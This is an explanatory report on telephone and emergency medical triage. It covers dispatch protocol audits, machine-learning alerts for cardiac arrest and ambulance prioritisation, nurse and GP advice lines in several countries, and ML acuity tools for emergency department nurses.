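HSSIB found the four cases through focus groups that it advertised mainly on social media, so the cases cannot show how common such mistakes were. According to the BBC's *Covid vulnerable not always assessed by NHS 111 early in pandemic*, the NHS said the two services had referred more than half a million patients for clinical assessment in March 2020. The investigators asked NHS England how many callers with underlying conditions got a callback from a clinician and how many got self-care advice. The figures they received left out the separate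 COVID-19 service and were not detailed enough to answer the question.

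## Emergency dispatch: protocol audits and machine-learning alerts

Ambulance services in many countries use the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS), the script that 999 used for Theo Tuikubulau. Jeff Clawson wrote the first version in the 1970s as a set of cards. The company Priority Dispatch now publishes it, and the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch (the Academy) sets standards for its use and accredits call centres. Where no clinician reviews the call handlers' results, the main check on their work is an audit of recorded calls.

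### From the first question to the ambulance

The call handler takes the address and telephone number, asks the caller to say exactly what happened, and then asks whether the patient is conscious and breathing. If both answers are no, the call gets a cardiac arrest code and the fastest response, according to *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*. In England, call handlers quickly ask earlier in the call whether the patient is breathing, whether the patient is awake, and whether the breathing is noisy. *A conversation analytical study of call openings in Emergency Medical Service calls* notes that they may not return to the questions about breathing and being awake, so an early wrong answer can go uncorrected.

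Next the call handler chooses one of 37 complaint protocols and asks its key questions. The answers place the call at one of six levels (Omega, Alpha, Bravo, Charlie, Delta and Echo), of which Echo is the most urgent. If a man rings because his wife has had a seizure, for example, the handler uses Protocol 12. The call is Alpha if the seizure has stopped and she is breathing regularly, and Delta if she is having one seizure after another, as *‘Blue-lighting’ seizure-related needs in care homes* explains. An answer can also move the call to another protocol, a step the Academy calls a shunt.

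The determinant code consists of the protocol number, the level and a final number. For example, 10-D-5 is a Delta code for chest pain in someone with a history of heart attack or angina. A caller's own diagnosis may have no code, much like Oliver Shelley's suspected meningitis in NHS Pathways. Miles Robinson's family told 999 that he felt as if he was having a heart attack, but Reeves (2025), in *Miles Robinson*, heard that the chest pain protocol has no code specific to heart attacks.

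In the United States, each centre decides with its medical director which ambulance to send for each code and how fast. In England, the Emergency Call Prioritisation Advisory Group assigns more than 1,700 MPDS outcomes (NHS England, 2024) to five national categories, the last of which needs no ambulance. The system's provider is responsible for the questions, as NHS England (2026) told another coroner. NHS England can therefore move a code to a different category but cannot rewrite the question that led to it.

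### What the auditors score

The Academy's *Board of Accreditation Review* (2021) for Confire, an American centre with about 120,000 calls a year, shows how the audits work. The centre had to review a random 1% to 3% of its calls, which came to 267 a month. It could add focused reviews of calls such as cardiac arrests and births. Reviewers check whether the call handler chose the right protocol, asked the questions properly, recorded the answers correctly and gave the right instructions. They then grade the call from "high compliance" to "non-compliant".

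The Academy then rescored 25 of Confire's calls to check the reviewers, and agreed completely on 23. Confire's reviewer had marked another call down to "partial compliance" because of a stray space in the final code, and the Academy raised it to "high". Both scored the remaining call as non-compliant. The Academy's reviewer noted an "inappropriate clarifier" ("You fell through the wood?") and praised the call handler for reassuring the patient.

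To be accredited, a centre can have at most 10% of reviewed calls in partial compliance, 10% in low compliance and 7% non-compliant, according to the International Academy of Emergency Medical Dispatch's *Accredited Center of Excellence* (2026). Confire also had to show that under-response and over-response each occurred in no more than 5% of cases. Reviewers compare the call handler's code with the code the protocol should have produced. They don't check it against the patient's condition, so these rates don't measure under-triage or over-triage.

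Accredited centres must also give ambulance crews a form for reporting problems with dispatch. This form may be more useful for finding under-triage because crews see the patient, but crews have to decide to fill it in.

Feedback to call handlers can be more flexible than the scoring suggests. Schultz (2025) discusses a case in *Quality Considerations* in which a caller mentions chest discomfort in the middle of a long account of heart problems, and the call handler opens the heart protocol instead of the chest pain one. This breaks the selection rules, but four of the five Delta codes are identical in both protocols. Schultz asks whether it is reasonable to record a critical deviation, the most serious kind, if the patient would get the same response and instructions. He is much less tolerant of call handlers who decide on the basis of "I think" or "I feel".

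Call handlers can override a code only to a higher level, so an override can cause over-triage but not under-triage. In *Green vs. Yellow*, Braunschweiger gives the example of a patient with a mild headache, normally an Alpha call, who says he has a condition that makes him lose consciousness quickly when he gets one. The call handler should document the reason for the override, and the quality team should review it. Yet dispatchers in Braunschweiger's training classes "invariably" tell him that their employers don't allow overrides. Many centres bought the software partly to remove that kind of judgement.

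### Does compliance make triage more accurate?

The Academy has 331 accredited centres. IAED Journal's *The Importance of Accreditation* argues that strict compliance reduces human error and leads to better outcomes. Clawson, who created MPDS and sits on the Academy's board of trustees, is the first author of all four of the article's references. The most relevant, from 1998, examined whether quality management raises compliance, not whether compliance helps patients. The same journal's *Your Level of Excellence* gives centres another reason to value high scores, recommending that they follow the protocols as "strong legal protection".

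Independent evidence is scarce, and much of it comes from Scandinavian systems that give nurses guidelines instead of a fixed script. *Preventable deaths following emergency medical dispatch* audited deaths after almost 200,000 Danish emergency calls. Eighteen deaths were potentially preventable, and in 13 of these the dispatcher had not followed the protocol. The audit does not report how often dispatchers failed to follow it in calls that ended well, but it cites a Norwegian study in which staff followed their protocol in 75% of calls. At that rate, only four or five of the 18 deaths would have involved a failure to follow protocol. The difference suggests that not following the protocol is dangerous, although auditors who know that a patient died may also look harder for mistakes.

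The content of the protocol also matters, because staff who followed a poor protocol perfectly would still miss the same patients every time. *A comparison of two emergency medical dispatch protocols with respect to accuracy* tested two Swedish protocols on simulated calls handled by the same staff. Sensitivity was 82.6% with one and 54.0% with the other. The staff had previously worked with only one of the protocols, which may explain part of the gap.

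Audits do find errors. Scotland's public services ombudsman (SPSO, 2025) upheld a complaint about a call handler who wrongly coded a caller's description of rasping breathing and blue lips. The ambulance service's own audit had reached the same conclusion. But this kind of audit cannot find an error in the script itself. In Theo's case, Wiltshire reported that the Academy confirmed the MPDS result but could not comment on the different result from NHS Pathways.

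### A correct call with the wrong priority

On 21 August 2023 a drug and alcohol worker rang 999 about Aran Bradbury, aged 34. The worker said Bradbury was not eating or drinking, seemed catatonic, would have taken illicit drugs, and might have a plan to end his life. The call handler asked the scripted questions and reached code 25-C-1, a category 3 code for a patient with altered consciousness and a history of mental illness. Paramedics arrived just over two hours after the call and resuscitated him from a cardiac arrest, but he died four days later.

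An auditor confirmed that the questions, code and category were correct. However, the next code, 25-C-2, which covers altered consciousness in someone who has taken substances, was category 2. Bradbury fitted both descriptions, but Leach (2024), in *Aran Bradbury*, heard that the program did not consider later codes once the answers matched 25-C-1. A patient could therefore get a slower ambulance because he had a mental illness as well as a possible overdose.

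The fault came from combining the order of the codes with the English mapping, each of which looked harmless alone. Both codes are at the Charlie level, so their order made little difference within MPDS. That order became dangerous when the English mapping put the first code in a slower category than the second. A call handler had no reason to notice this, and an auditor checking the call against the script would have had to pass it.

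Under guidance from 2021, a clinician should review a call about a threat of suicide within 30 minutes, and the call should automatically become category 2 if nobody has reviewed it within 40. Without a review, Bradbury's call should have been upgraded at about 1.47pm, almost an hour and a half before the crew arrived. Leach mentions neither a review nor an upgrade, and does not say whether a faster ambulance would have saved Bradbury. NHS England replied that it had asked the Academy to change the software. Until the software is changed, ambulance services must manually move these calls to category 2 if the patient has used medication or other substances.

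Jeffrey Tyler was alone at home in Wales in February 2024 when he rang 999 with chest pain and difficulty breathing. During the 40-minute call, his breathing worsened and he began to vomit. The call handlers followed MPDS correctly and kept him at Amber 1, then the second-highest priority. An ambulance arrived more than four hours after the call ended, too late to revive him. The coroner found in *Jeffrey Tyler* (Saunders, 2025) that his deterioration would have been clear to any clinician.

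Wales has since given clinicians a larger role in setting the response category for less critical calls. Since December 2025, these calls have first received one of three screening codes based on the MPDS result, and a clinician has then set the category, according to the Welsh Ambulance Services' *Shifting the Response Paradigm* (2026). This could help someone like Tyler if the clinician hears the call or reviews it quickly, but less if the clinician reads only the first answers.

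### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Software can also check calls while they are in progress. In Copenhagen, where the dispatchers are nurses and paramedics, a machine-learning model analysed the words in emergency calls and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested whether the model's alerts helped dispatchers recognise cardiac arrests.

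Between September 2018 and December 2019 the model processed 169,049 calls. When it flagged a suspected cardiac arrest, a computer randomized whether the dispatcher saw the alert. A dispatcher who accepted an alert was supposed to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle immediately. The main analysis covered 654 flagged calls in which the national register later confirmed an arrest.

| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
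|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time from start of call to recognition | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 42 s |
| Average time from alert to recognition | 20 s | 22 s |
| Dispatcher started instructions for resuscitation | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. A rough calculation from the counts puts the difference in recognition between about 2 percentage points worse and 7 better, so a modest benefit is still possible.

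The model was better than the dispatchers at finding cardiac arrests, with a sensitivity of 85.0% compared with 77.5% across all the calls it processed. Its specificity was lower, at 97.4% compared with 99.6%, and because arrests are rare, more than four in five of its alerts were false alarms.

If dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 (2.7%) more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised. Some services would accept that because minutes matter so much in a cardiac arrest, but the trial did not measure how many more patients would have survived.

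### Choosing who gets the next ambulance

The second trial, MADLAD, took place at two Swedish dispatch centres, where nurses answer the calls and set priorities with rule-based software. It concerned a different decision, namely which patient to send an ambulance to when one becomes free and at least two low-priority patients are waiting.

In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (2026), Spangler, Morelli and colleagues gave dispatchers a tool for making that choice. It combined the patient's details, the nurse's recorded answers and words from the free-text notes into a risk score. The score was based on the predicted risk of outcomes such as an abnormal first examination by the crew, hospital admission and death. In a randomly chosen half of the situations, dispatchers saw which patient had the highest score. Whether or not they saw this, they talked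 to the nurses before sending the ambulance.

The researchers counted a choice as correct if the ambulance went to the patient with the highest National Early Warning Score, which is based on the crew's first measurements of pulse, breathing and other vital signs. Ties also counted as correct. The trial included 1,245 situations.

| How the patient was chosen | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| At random (simulated) | 55.7% |
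| Staff without the score | 62.5% |
| Staff with the score | 68.3% |
| Always following the score (estimated) | 72.2% |

Seeing the score made staff more likely to choose the patient the tool selected. They did so 80.9% of the time with the score and 54.0% without it. They also decided faster with the score, typically in 96 seconds instead of 202, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

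Staff overrode the tool in 19.1% of situations and usually made the choice worse. Following the tool in those situations would have raised the overall result by 3.9 percentage points, which means the tool was right about 20 points more often than staff when they disagreed. Some overrides may still have been sensible, because vital signs do not capture every reason a patient's need is urgent, such as severe pain.

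The evidence for a benefit is fragile. The odds ratio for a correct choice was 1.28, with an interval from 1.00 to 1.63, and Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that a different random seed for filling in missing measurements could make the result non-significant. They stopped the trial before reaching their planned 1,500 situations because one of them had to finish a doctoral thesis. Dispatchers may also have repeated some comparisons in the hope of seeing the score. The trial did not show better patient outcomes, and it included only patients whom a nurse had already rated as low priority.

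Few other tools have been tested this rigorously. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a September 2026 review, lists five studies of support for dispatch decisions. Only one was a randomised trial. Three developed and tested models on past data, and one compared a language model's answers to written scenarios with those of experts.

### Why an accurate alert may change little

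The alerts in Blomberg and colleagues' trial could add little, because dispatchers who saw no alert still recognised 90.5% of the arrests that the model had flagged. The researchers think that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts and that more training might have helped. But even full compliance could have improved the result by only 9.5 percentage points, and they had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10. The model's higher overall sensitivity was a poor guide to its usefulness, because dispatchers would have found most of the arrests it flagged anyway.

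Because more than four in five alerts were wrong, dispatchers had good reason to ask another question before sending a doctor, but by the time the caller had answered, the 20-second advantage was gone. The tool also gave no reasons for its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so a dispatcher could not tell whether an alert came from a description of gasping or from an unrelated phrase.

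More information might not have solved this. The Swedish tool showed whether each of the model's choices was high or low confidence. High-confidence choices were correct 78.5% of the time and low-confidence choices 67.4%, but staff followed them almost equally often (81.7% and 80.3%).

The Swedish tool probably had more influence because its advice was easier to follow. An ambulance was about to leave anyway, and staff only had to choose which patient should get it. Without the tool, they did little better than chance, so they had more to gain from its advice. In Copenhagen, accepting a false alert could tie up an ambulance and a doctor needed by another patient.

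Staff could learn when to trust a tool if they found out how their disagreements with it turned out. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026), a study of dispatchers who send specialist teams, considers it feasible at the early triage stage to collect feedback each shift on a few cases in which the clinician and the model disagreed. It also warns against judging a dispatch only by whether the crew gave critical care, because the crew has information the dispatcher lacked.

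Both trials involved clinicians, and neither used MPDS. Spangler and colleagues expect a similar tool to help more where call takers have less training. That is plausible, but an MPDS call handler may have less freedom to act on the tool's alerts. If the centre forbids overrides and the auditor marks down unscripted questions, a call handler who believes an alert could still have to send the code on the screen.

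## Nurse and GP-supervised advice lines in other countries

On Sweden's 1177 advice line, a registered nurse takes the call, works through the triage program and decides what the patient should do. In Dutch out-of-hours services, an assistant takes the call under a GP's supervision. Denmark has a nurse-led service in one region and a GP-led service that doesn't use an algorithm in another. All of these services involve a clinician earlier than England's two-step model does.

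| Service | Who takes the call | Algorithm | Where another clinician comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1177, Sweden | Registered nurse | Compulsory | The nurse decides independently |
| Out-of-hours centres, Netherlands | Triage assistant | Netherlands Triage Standard | A GP supervises, during the call or afterwards |
| GP cooperative, Central Denmark | GP or final-year GP trainee | None | The GP decides independently |
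| 1813, Copenhagen region | Nurse, or a doctor for about a third of calls | Compulsory for nurses, optional for doctors | The nurse can pass the call to a doctor |

### Nurses and their software at 1177

Sweden introduced its 1177 nurse advice line region by region between 2003 and 2013, partly to reduce unnecessary healthcare visits, according to *Observational study of the implementation of telephone advice nursing in Sweden*. The line normally takes about five million calls a year. The nurse enters the caller's main symptom into a computer program, which supplies questions, guidelines and medical information.

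Nurses must use the program but do not always use it as intended. *Malpractice claimed calls within the Swedish Healthcare Direct* (Björkman, Engström and colleagues, 2021) summarises observation and interview studies by Holmström and others, which found that experienced nurses sometimes opened the program only after the call, to confirm what they had already decided. Nurses also learned how to make the program give the result they thought was right for the patient. The record then shows the nurse and the program in agreement, although the program did not influence the decision.

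At 1177, the same nurse enters the answers and makes the decision. A drawback is that researchers have no separate result to compare with the nurse's decision. In England, the call handler's result already exists when a nurse rings back, so researchers can compare the two.

Nurses can have good reasons to depart from the program. It requires them to choose a single main symptom, which is awkward when a caller describes several problems, and its recommendations sometimes conflict with local clinical practice.

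### What the malpractice claims show

Björkman and colleagues analysed all 35 malpractice claims about calls to the 1177 advice line from 2011 to 2018 and compared them with the 33 claims from 2003 to 2010 that Ernesäter and colleagues had studied. Each investigation could list several causes.

| | 2003–2010 (33 claims) | 2011–2018 (35 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient died | 13 | 10 |
| Nurse did not follow or use the program | 7 | 18 |
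| Nurse asked too few questions | 10 | 7 |
| Nurse did not listen to the caller | 12 | 1 |
| Nurse assumed the most probable diagnosis | 8 | 7 |
| High workload | 6 | 6 |
| Fault in the program | 5 | 3 |

The increase from 7 to 18 is weaker evidence for following the program than it appears, because the investigators changed. Until 2011, the national health board investigated each case. Since then, healthcare providers have investigated their own errors, without standard categories for the causes. A provider that requires its nurses to use the program is likely to notice when one of them did not. No one knows how often nurses ignore the program in calls that end well, but the observation studies suggest that it may be common.

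The change of investigator also makes it hard to interpret the fall in communication errors, from 22 cases to 14. Björkman and colleagues suggest that nurses may have improved by listening to recordings of their own calls. Providers reported this measure in 16 of the later cases and none of the earlier ones. The listening came after the error in each case, so it could only have helped with later calls.

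Providers mostly responded by training or coaching nurses. Only one case led to a change in the organisation, although investigators had blamed high workload in six. In a separate interview study, nurses who had been involved in malpractice claims said they were always aware of how many callers were waiting, which could make them end calls too early.

Thirty-five claims in eight years is roughly one per million calls, but this rate does not measure safety. Björkman and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 10% of medical errors in Sweden are reported, and they think only the most severe injuries from 1177 calls lead to a claim. Ernesäter's analysis of incident reports found that other healthcare providers, who see the patients sent to them unnecessarily, often complained of over-triage. Malpractice claims, by contrast, usually concern patients who needed care sooner.

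### How Dutch GPs supervise

Dutch patients generally have to ring an out-of-hours centre before going to an emergency department, though anyone can ring for an ambulance if a life seems to be in danger (*Development and internal validation of a diagnostic prediction model for life-threatening events*). An assistant first checks for immediate threats to life, then chooses one of 56 main complaints. After about five questions, the Netherlands Triage Standard produces an urgency level (*Accuracy of urgency allocation in patients with shortness of breath*). U1 means an ambulance within 15 minutes, U2 means a GP within an hour, and U5 means telephone advice.

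Researchers usually call the assistants "triage nurses", but perhaps few of them are nurses. Researchers interviewed 24 of them at nine centres for *Tinkering and overruling the computer decision support system* (2020), and 20 were doctors' assistants.

Assistants can ask the supervising GP for advice during the call, or the GP can take it over. In the two studies described below, assistants consulted a GP in about 52% of calls about chest discomfort and 59% of calls about a suspected stroke. If an assistant gives advice without asking, a GP reads the record within a few hours and either authorises it or has someone ring the patient back, according to *Call-duration and triage decisions in out of hours cooperatives*. By then, a patient who was given wrong advice may have been following it for hours.

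The GP who authorises a call afterwards also depends on what the assistant wrote. In a disciplinary case in the Staatscourant (2019), the Dutch government gazette, a GP described authorising a record of arm symptoms that also mentioned mild chest pain. The GP thought the symptoms were not serious because the patient had reported stress and muscle pain and had then cancelled. The GP said that, in hindsight, it would have been wise to question the assistant or ring the patient before authorising the record.

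Some assistants avoid the GP's supervision. In the interviews, assistants who disagreed with the program said they adjusted the answers to get the result they wanted, overrode the result, followed it anyway, or handed the decision to the GP. One assistant wanted an ambulance for a woman with pressing chest pain and recorded the pain as severe. The program then gave U1, and the assistant no longer had to justify the decision to the GP.

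That patient got a faster response, but an assistant could use the same method to make a result less urgent. Experienced assistants were more likely to adjust answers or override results, while beginners more often followed the program or asked the GP, so a GP may hear little about the most confident staff's decisions. Some assistants followed results they disagreed with because managers assessed their calls on whether they had followed the program.

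### Do Dutch overrides help?

Two studies from Utrecht compared the program's urgency level with the final level, after any override by the assistant or GP. The researchers listened to calls from nine centres between 2014 and 2016 and got each patient's diagnosis from their own GP. *Accuracy of telephone triage in primary care patients with chest discomfort* (Wouters, Rutten and colleagues, 2020) looked for acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks and unstable angina. *Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack* (Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues, 2020) looked for strokes and transient ischaemic attacks ("mini-strokes"). Both studies also looked for other life-threatening conditions.

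| | Chest discomfort | Suspected stroke |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,023 | 1,269 |
| Had one of the serious conditions | 285 | 696 |
| Program's result overridden | 13.2% | 42.6% |
| Sensitivity: program alone | 73% | 72% |
| Sensitivity: final result | 86% | 86% |
| Specificity: program alone | 43% | 48% |
| Specificity: final result | 34% | 40% |

In the chest study, the program gave 76 of the 285 seriously ill patients a low urgency (U3 or below). Staff raised 37 of them to a high urgency and wrongly lowered two of the 209 the program had rated high. This is some of the clearest evidence that people working with a triage algorithm can catch under-triage, but 41 seriously ill patients (14%) still ended with a low urgency.

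The overrides also gave a high urgency to about 143 more patients who were not seriously ill. About one in five of the patients added to the urgent group was seriously ill, compared with fewer than one in ten of all those the program had rated low. Staff were therefore about twice as good as chance at choosing which patients to upgrade, and not simply more cautious.

The trade-off was better for suspected strokes. By a rough calculation from the published percentages, overrides gave adequate urgency ratings to about 97 additional seriously ill patients, but also led to about 46 additional urgent ratings for other patients. Erkelens and colleagues say this did not reduce efficiency, because the confidence intervals for specificity overlap. Overlapping intervals do not show that specificity was unchanged, especially when both figures come from the same patients, but the increase in urgent ratings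 for other patients was small.

Neither study can show how much of the improvement came from the GPs. Staff also recorded some overrides so poorly that the final urgency was unclear in about 15% of the chest calls and 20% of the stroke calls. For example, an assistant might promise an immediate ambulance while the system still showed U3. A panel of GPs who did not know the diagnoses had to decide what the final urgency had been. An analysis of the computer records alone would have missed many of these overrides.

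Staff in these Dutch studies mostly made results more urgent, whereas the English nurses in Sexton and colleagues' study downgraded 74% of calls. The Dutch studies covered only two high-risk problems, while the English study covered calls of all kinds, so the difference does not show that Dutch staff are more cautious in general.

A better algorithm would leave less for staff to correct. *Evaluation of the Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score* reports that two heart-risk scores would lead to fewer unnecessary referrals than the current chest pain protocol, with similar safety. Manten, Melessen and colleagues (2026) followed this with a prospective study, *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage*, but only 280 of the 1,254 eligible patients completed it.

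### Missed heart attacks despite a GP's involvement

Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues (2022), in *Missed Acute Coronary Syndrome During Telephone Triage at Out-of-Hours Primary Care*, examined 15 calls about patients who had a missed heart attack or died of an acute heart problem after the call. They compared these with 120 calls about similar symptoms in patients of the same age and sex, with no missed heart problem.

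| | Missed cases (15) | Comparison calls (120) |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant consulted the GP | 13 (87%) | 59 (49%) |
| GP took over the call | 6 (40%) | 12 (10%) |
| Patient received a high urgency | 5 (33%) | 90 (75%) |

Erkelens and colleagues think GPs were consulted more often in the missed cases because assistants ask for help with difficult calls. The difference does not show that consulting a GP made triage more dangerous. If a GP recognises a heart attack and sends an ambulance, the call is not counted as a missed case, so the study cannot show how many patients the GPs saved. It does show that involving a GP is not enough to prevent missed cases, since a GP was consulted in nearly all of them.

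Fifteen other GPs then listened to the calls without knowing the outcomes. They rated the triage unsafe in 73% of assessments of the missed cases and 22.5% of assessments of the comparison calls. They often criticised inadequate checks for immediate danger and a lack of advice about when to ring back. The GPs could hear problems in many of the missed cases, but missed heart attacks are so rare that most calls that sound unsafe must end without one. Such ratings also have limited reliability, according to a related paper, *Limited reliability of experts' assessment of telephone triage in primary care patients*.

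Keeping the outcome from the assessors was an improvement on an earlier Swedish study, whose assessors knew which calls had led to malpractice claims, as Erkelens and colleagues point out. In that study, Ernesäter and colleagues compared 26 such calls with 26 ordinary calls to 1177. Nurses asked more closed questions in the malpractice calls and learned less about the symptoms.

### GPs and nurses in Denmark

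Until 2014, GPs triaged out-of-hours calls across Denmark. The Capital Region, which includes Copenhagen, then set up the 1813 helpline, where nurses use decision software and can pass calls to a doctor. Central Denmark kept GP triage. *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage conducted by general practitioners* (Graversen, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) compares the two systems. For the study, 24 doctors assessed 1,294 randomly selected calls recorded in late 2016. The researchers tried to hide who had taken each call by covering identifying details with beeps.

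| | GPs | Nurses at 1813 | Other doctors at 1813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 7.3% | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| Over-triage | 4.3% | 9.1% | 8.2% |
| Average length of call | 2 min 57 s | 4 min 44 s | 4 min 1 s |

For every 1,000 calls, the nurses under-triaged about 36 fewer patients than the GPs and over-triaged about 48 more. Assessors rated the nurses as poor at asking essential questions in 28% of their calls, compared with 36% for the GPs. When a nurse passed a call to a doctor, the assessors heard only the nurse's part, so the doctor's decision did not improve the nurses' results.

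The assessors tended to favour colleagues from their own service, and none of them was a nurse, which makes the nurses' lower rate of under-triage more convincing. The assessors still rated the nurses lower for overall professional quality, with a median of 6 out of 10 compared with 7 for the GPs.

The study cannot show whether the software caused the difference, because GPs and nurses also differed in training, region and pay. GPs received a fee for each service, which may have encouraged short calls, while the doctors at 1813 were paid by the hour. These doctors worked for the same helpline as the nurses but did not have to use the software, and they under-triaged more patients than the nurses did. That is consistent with a benefit from the software, but a rough calculation suggests that this difference could be due to chance.

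Only one doctor assessed each call, and nobody checked what happened to the patients. Graversen and colleagues cite two large randomised trials that did follow patients, one of daytime calls and one of out-of-hours calls. Neither found more deaths or hospital admissions when nurses rather than GPs triaged patients.

### NHS 24 and Healthdirect

While Denmark's Capital Region replaced GPs with nurses, Scotland's NHS 24 is giving more responsibility to staff who are not clinicians. It has adopted the "Clinical Reasoning Engine", a program from the publisher Elsevier that covers about 300 symptom categories and can consider several symptoms together. NHS 24's chief information officer told Malone and Evans that patients no longer have to wait for a clinical assessment when the program's output is "clinically safe" (*How NHS 24 and Elsevier are turning uncertainty into confident, clinically safe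 decisions*).

This means clinicians contribute mainly to the design of the program rather than to individual calls. Before the launch, NHS 24 compared the program's results with clinicians' decisions, and its medical director and nursing staff reviewed the pathways. This approach could work well for common, predictable problems. But the article is promotional material from Elsevier and does not report how often the program and the clinicians disagreed, or which was more cautious. NHS 24 is also considering offering the program to patients online.

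Australia's Healthdirect is closer to 1177, because nurses answer the calls.

### Why the error rates are not comparable

The Dutch chest study found that 14% of seriously ill patients were under-triaged, while the Danish study found that nurses under-triaged 3.7% of all calls, so the two rates are not directly comparable. The 41 under-triaged Dutch patients were 2% of everyone who rang about chest discomfort. That figure is not comparable with the Danish one either, because the Dutch researchers judged under-triage by later diagnoses and the Danish researchers used doctors' opinions of a recording.

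Measured safety depends just as much on which callers are studied. *Development and testing of the KERNset* cites earlier research in which about 10% of telephone triage contacts were potentially unsafe, compared with 50% when researchers posed as high-risk patients. The same service could therefore look five times as unsafe if it were tested only with high-risk callers.

The cut-off for "urgent" also differed between the studies. It was one hour in the Dutch chest study and six hours in Sexton and colleagues' study, so a heart attack patient triaged to be seen within three hours would count as under-triaged only in the Dutch study.

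A fairer test would give the same simulated calls to nurses, GPs, and assistants with a supervising GP, and score them all against the same standard. The Dutch assistants would be able to consult their GP as usual, and the test would record both their first and final decisions. Otherwise, the results would again not show how much the supervision had added.

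## Machine-learning acuity recommendations for emergency department nurses

In some emergency departments, machine-learning software recommends an acuity level based on the nurse's measurements and the patient's records. TriageGO gives the nurse a recommendation to review, while KATE alerts the nurse if its recommendation differs from the level the nurse has already chosen.

### How nurses choose a level without software

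Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI). The nurse first checks whether the patient needs an immediate life-saving intervention and, if so, assigns level 1. A patient who is in a high-risk condition, newly confused or in severe distress gets level 2. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many types of resource the patient will need, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous fluids. Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. Dangerous vital signs can move a level 3 patient up to level 2.

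Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, compared the triage levels nurses assigned with what happened next in 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments. A level 3 patient, for example, counted as under-triaged if staff later gave one of a list of critical treatments. Nurses under-triaged 3.3% of patients and over-triaged 28.9%. They assigned level 1 or 2 to only 65.9% of the patients who needed critical treatment. They also put 61.4% of all patients in level 3, which gives staff little guidance on the order in which to see them.

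The standard is harsh because meeting it would require the nurse to know everything the department discovered later. But some errors look avoidable. Nearly 12,000 level 3 patients counted as under-triaged because they needed concentrated glucose, a treatment for dangerously low blood sugar, and about half of them were taking insulin or a similar diabetes drug. A program that reads medication lists could warn the nurse about that risk. Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than white patients, after adjustment for age, illness and vital signs.

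Error rates depend heavily on the test. In *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, 69 Swiss nurses under-triaged 26.8% of written cases, eight times the Californian rate. The gap does not measure skill alone, because written cases supply a fixed set of facts and experts decide the right answer. Sibilio, Van Grootven and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*, note that researchers still have no agreed way to measure triage accuracy. Anyone assessing a claim that software has improved "accuracy" therefore needs to check who decided the correct triage level.

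### How TriageGO reaches a level

TriageGO began at Johns Hopkins University and is now a commercial product, as Hinson and Levin, in *Data-Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage*, recount. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, describe how it works. It uses the patient's age, sex, means of arrival, main complaint, active medical problems and five vital signs: heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen level, temperature and systolic blood pressure. From these it predicts the risk of three outcomes:

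- critical care, meaning admission to intensive care or death in hospital
- emergency surgery within 12 hours of leaving the emergency department
- admission to hospital

The model is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each hospital gets a version fitted to its own data. Thresholds then convert the three risks into a recommended level. The level is 1 or 2 for patients with a high enough risk of critical care or emergency surgery. For the remaining patients, it is 3, 4 or 5, depending on their risk of admission.

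Suppose the 71-year-old father with stomach pain had walked into a department that uses the software. In this invented example, his risks are 2% for critical care, 3% for emergency surgery and 35% for admission. If level 2 starts at a 5% risk of critical care or a 5% risk of emergency surgery, and level 3 at a 15% risk of admission, the software recommends level 3. Lowering both level 2 thresholds to 3% would move him to level 2, along with many patients who turn out to have indigestion.

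The recommendation appears within seconds, with a plain-language explanation of which facts raised or lowered the patient's estimated risk. The software produces this explanation using Shapley values, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs. If the average patient has a 20% risk of admission, the father's age might add 12 percentage points, his complaint might add 5, and his normal oxygen level might subtract 2, giving 35%. The explanation cannot include that he is lying very still with a rigid belly, because nobody entered that, and a nurse who notices should choose level 2.

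The lower levels also mean something different in TriageGO than in ESI. A healthy 30-year-old with chest pain may need blood tests, an ECG and an X-ray, which makes the patient level 3 under ESI. But the patient is unlikely to be admitted, so TriageGO may recommend level 4. TriageGO's recommendation can therefore differ from the level chosen by a nurse who has applied ESI correctly.

### Before and after at three departments

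Taylor and colleagues tested TriageGO at three departments in one health system in the north-eastern United States. Their study, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (NEJM AI, 2025), compared the 180 days before each department introduced the software with the 180 days after. The manufacturer funded it. Levin and colleagues report how the 174,648 visits were spread across the levels (the top row comes from subtracting the other two from the total):

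| Nurse's final level | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| 4 or 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| All visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |

Nurses rated 83.1% of patients who went on to need critical care as level 1 or 2, up from 78.8%. The share did not change among patients who needed emergency surgery.

Nurses here caught more of the patients who needed critical care while rating a smaller share of all patients as urgent, so they seem to have become better at recognizing who was seriously ill. Nurses usually catch more such patients by rating more people as urgent, as in the Dutch telephone studies. About one in six patients who needed critical care still got level 3 or lower.

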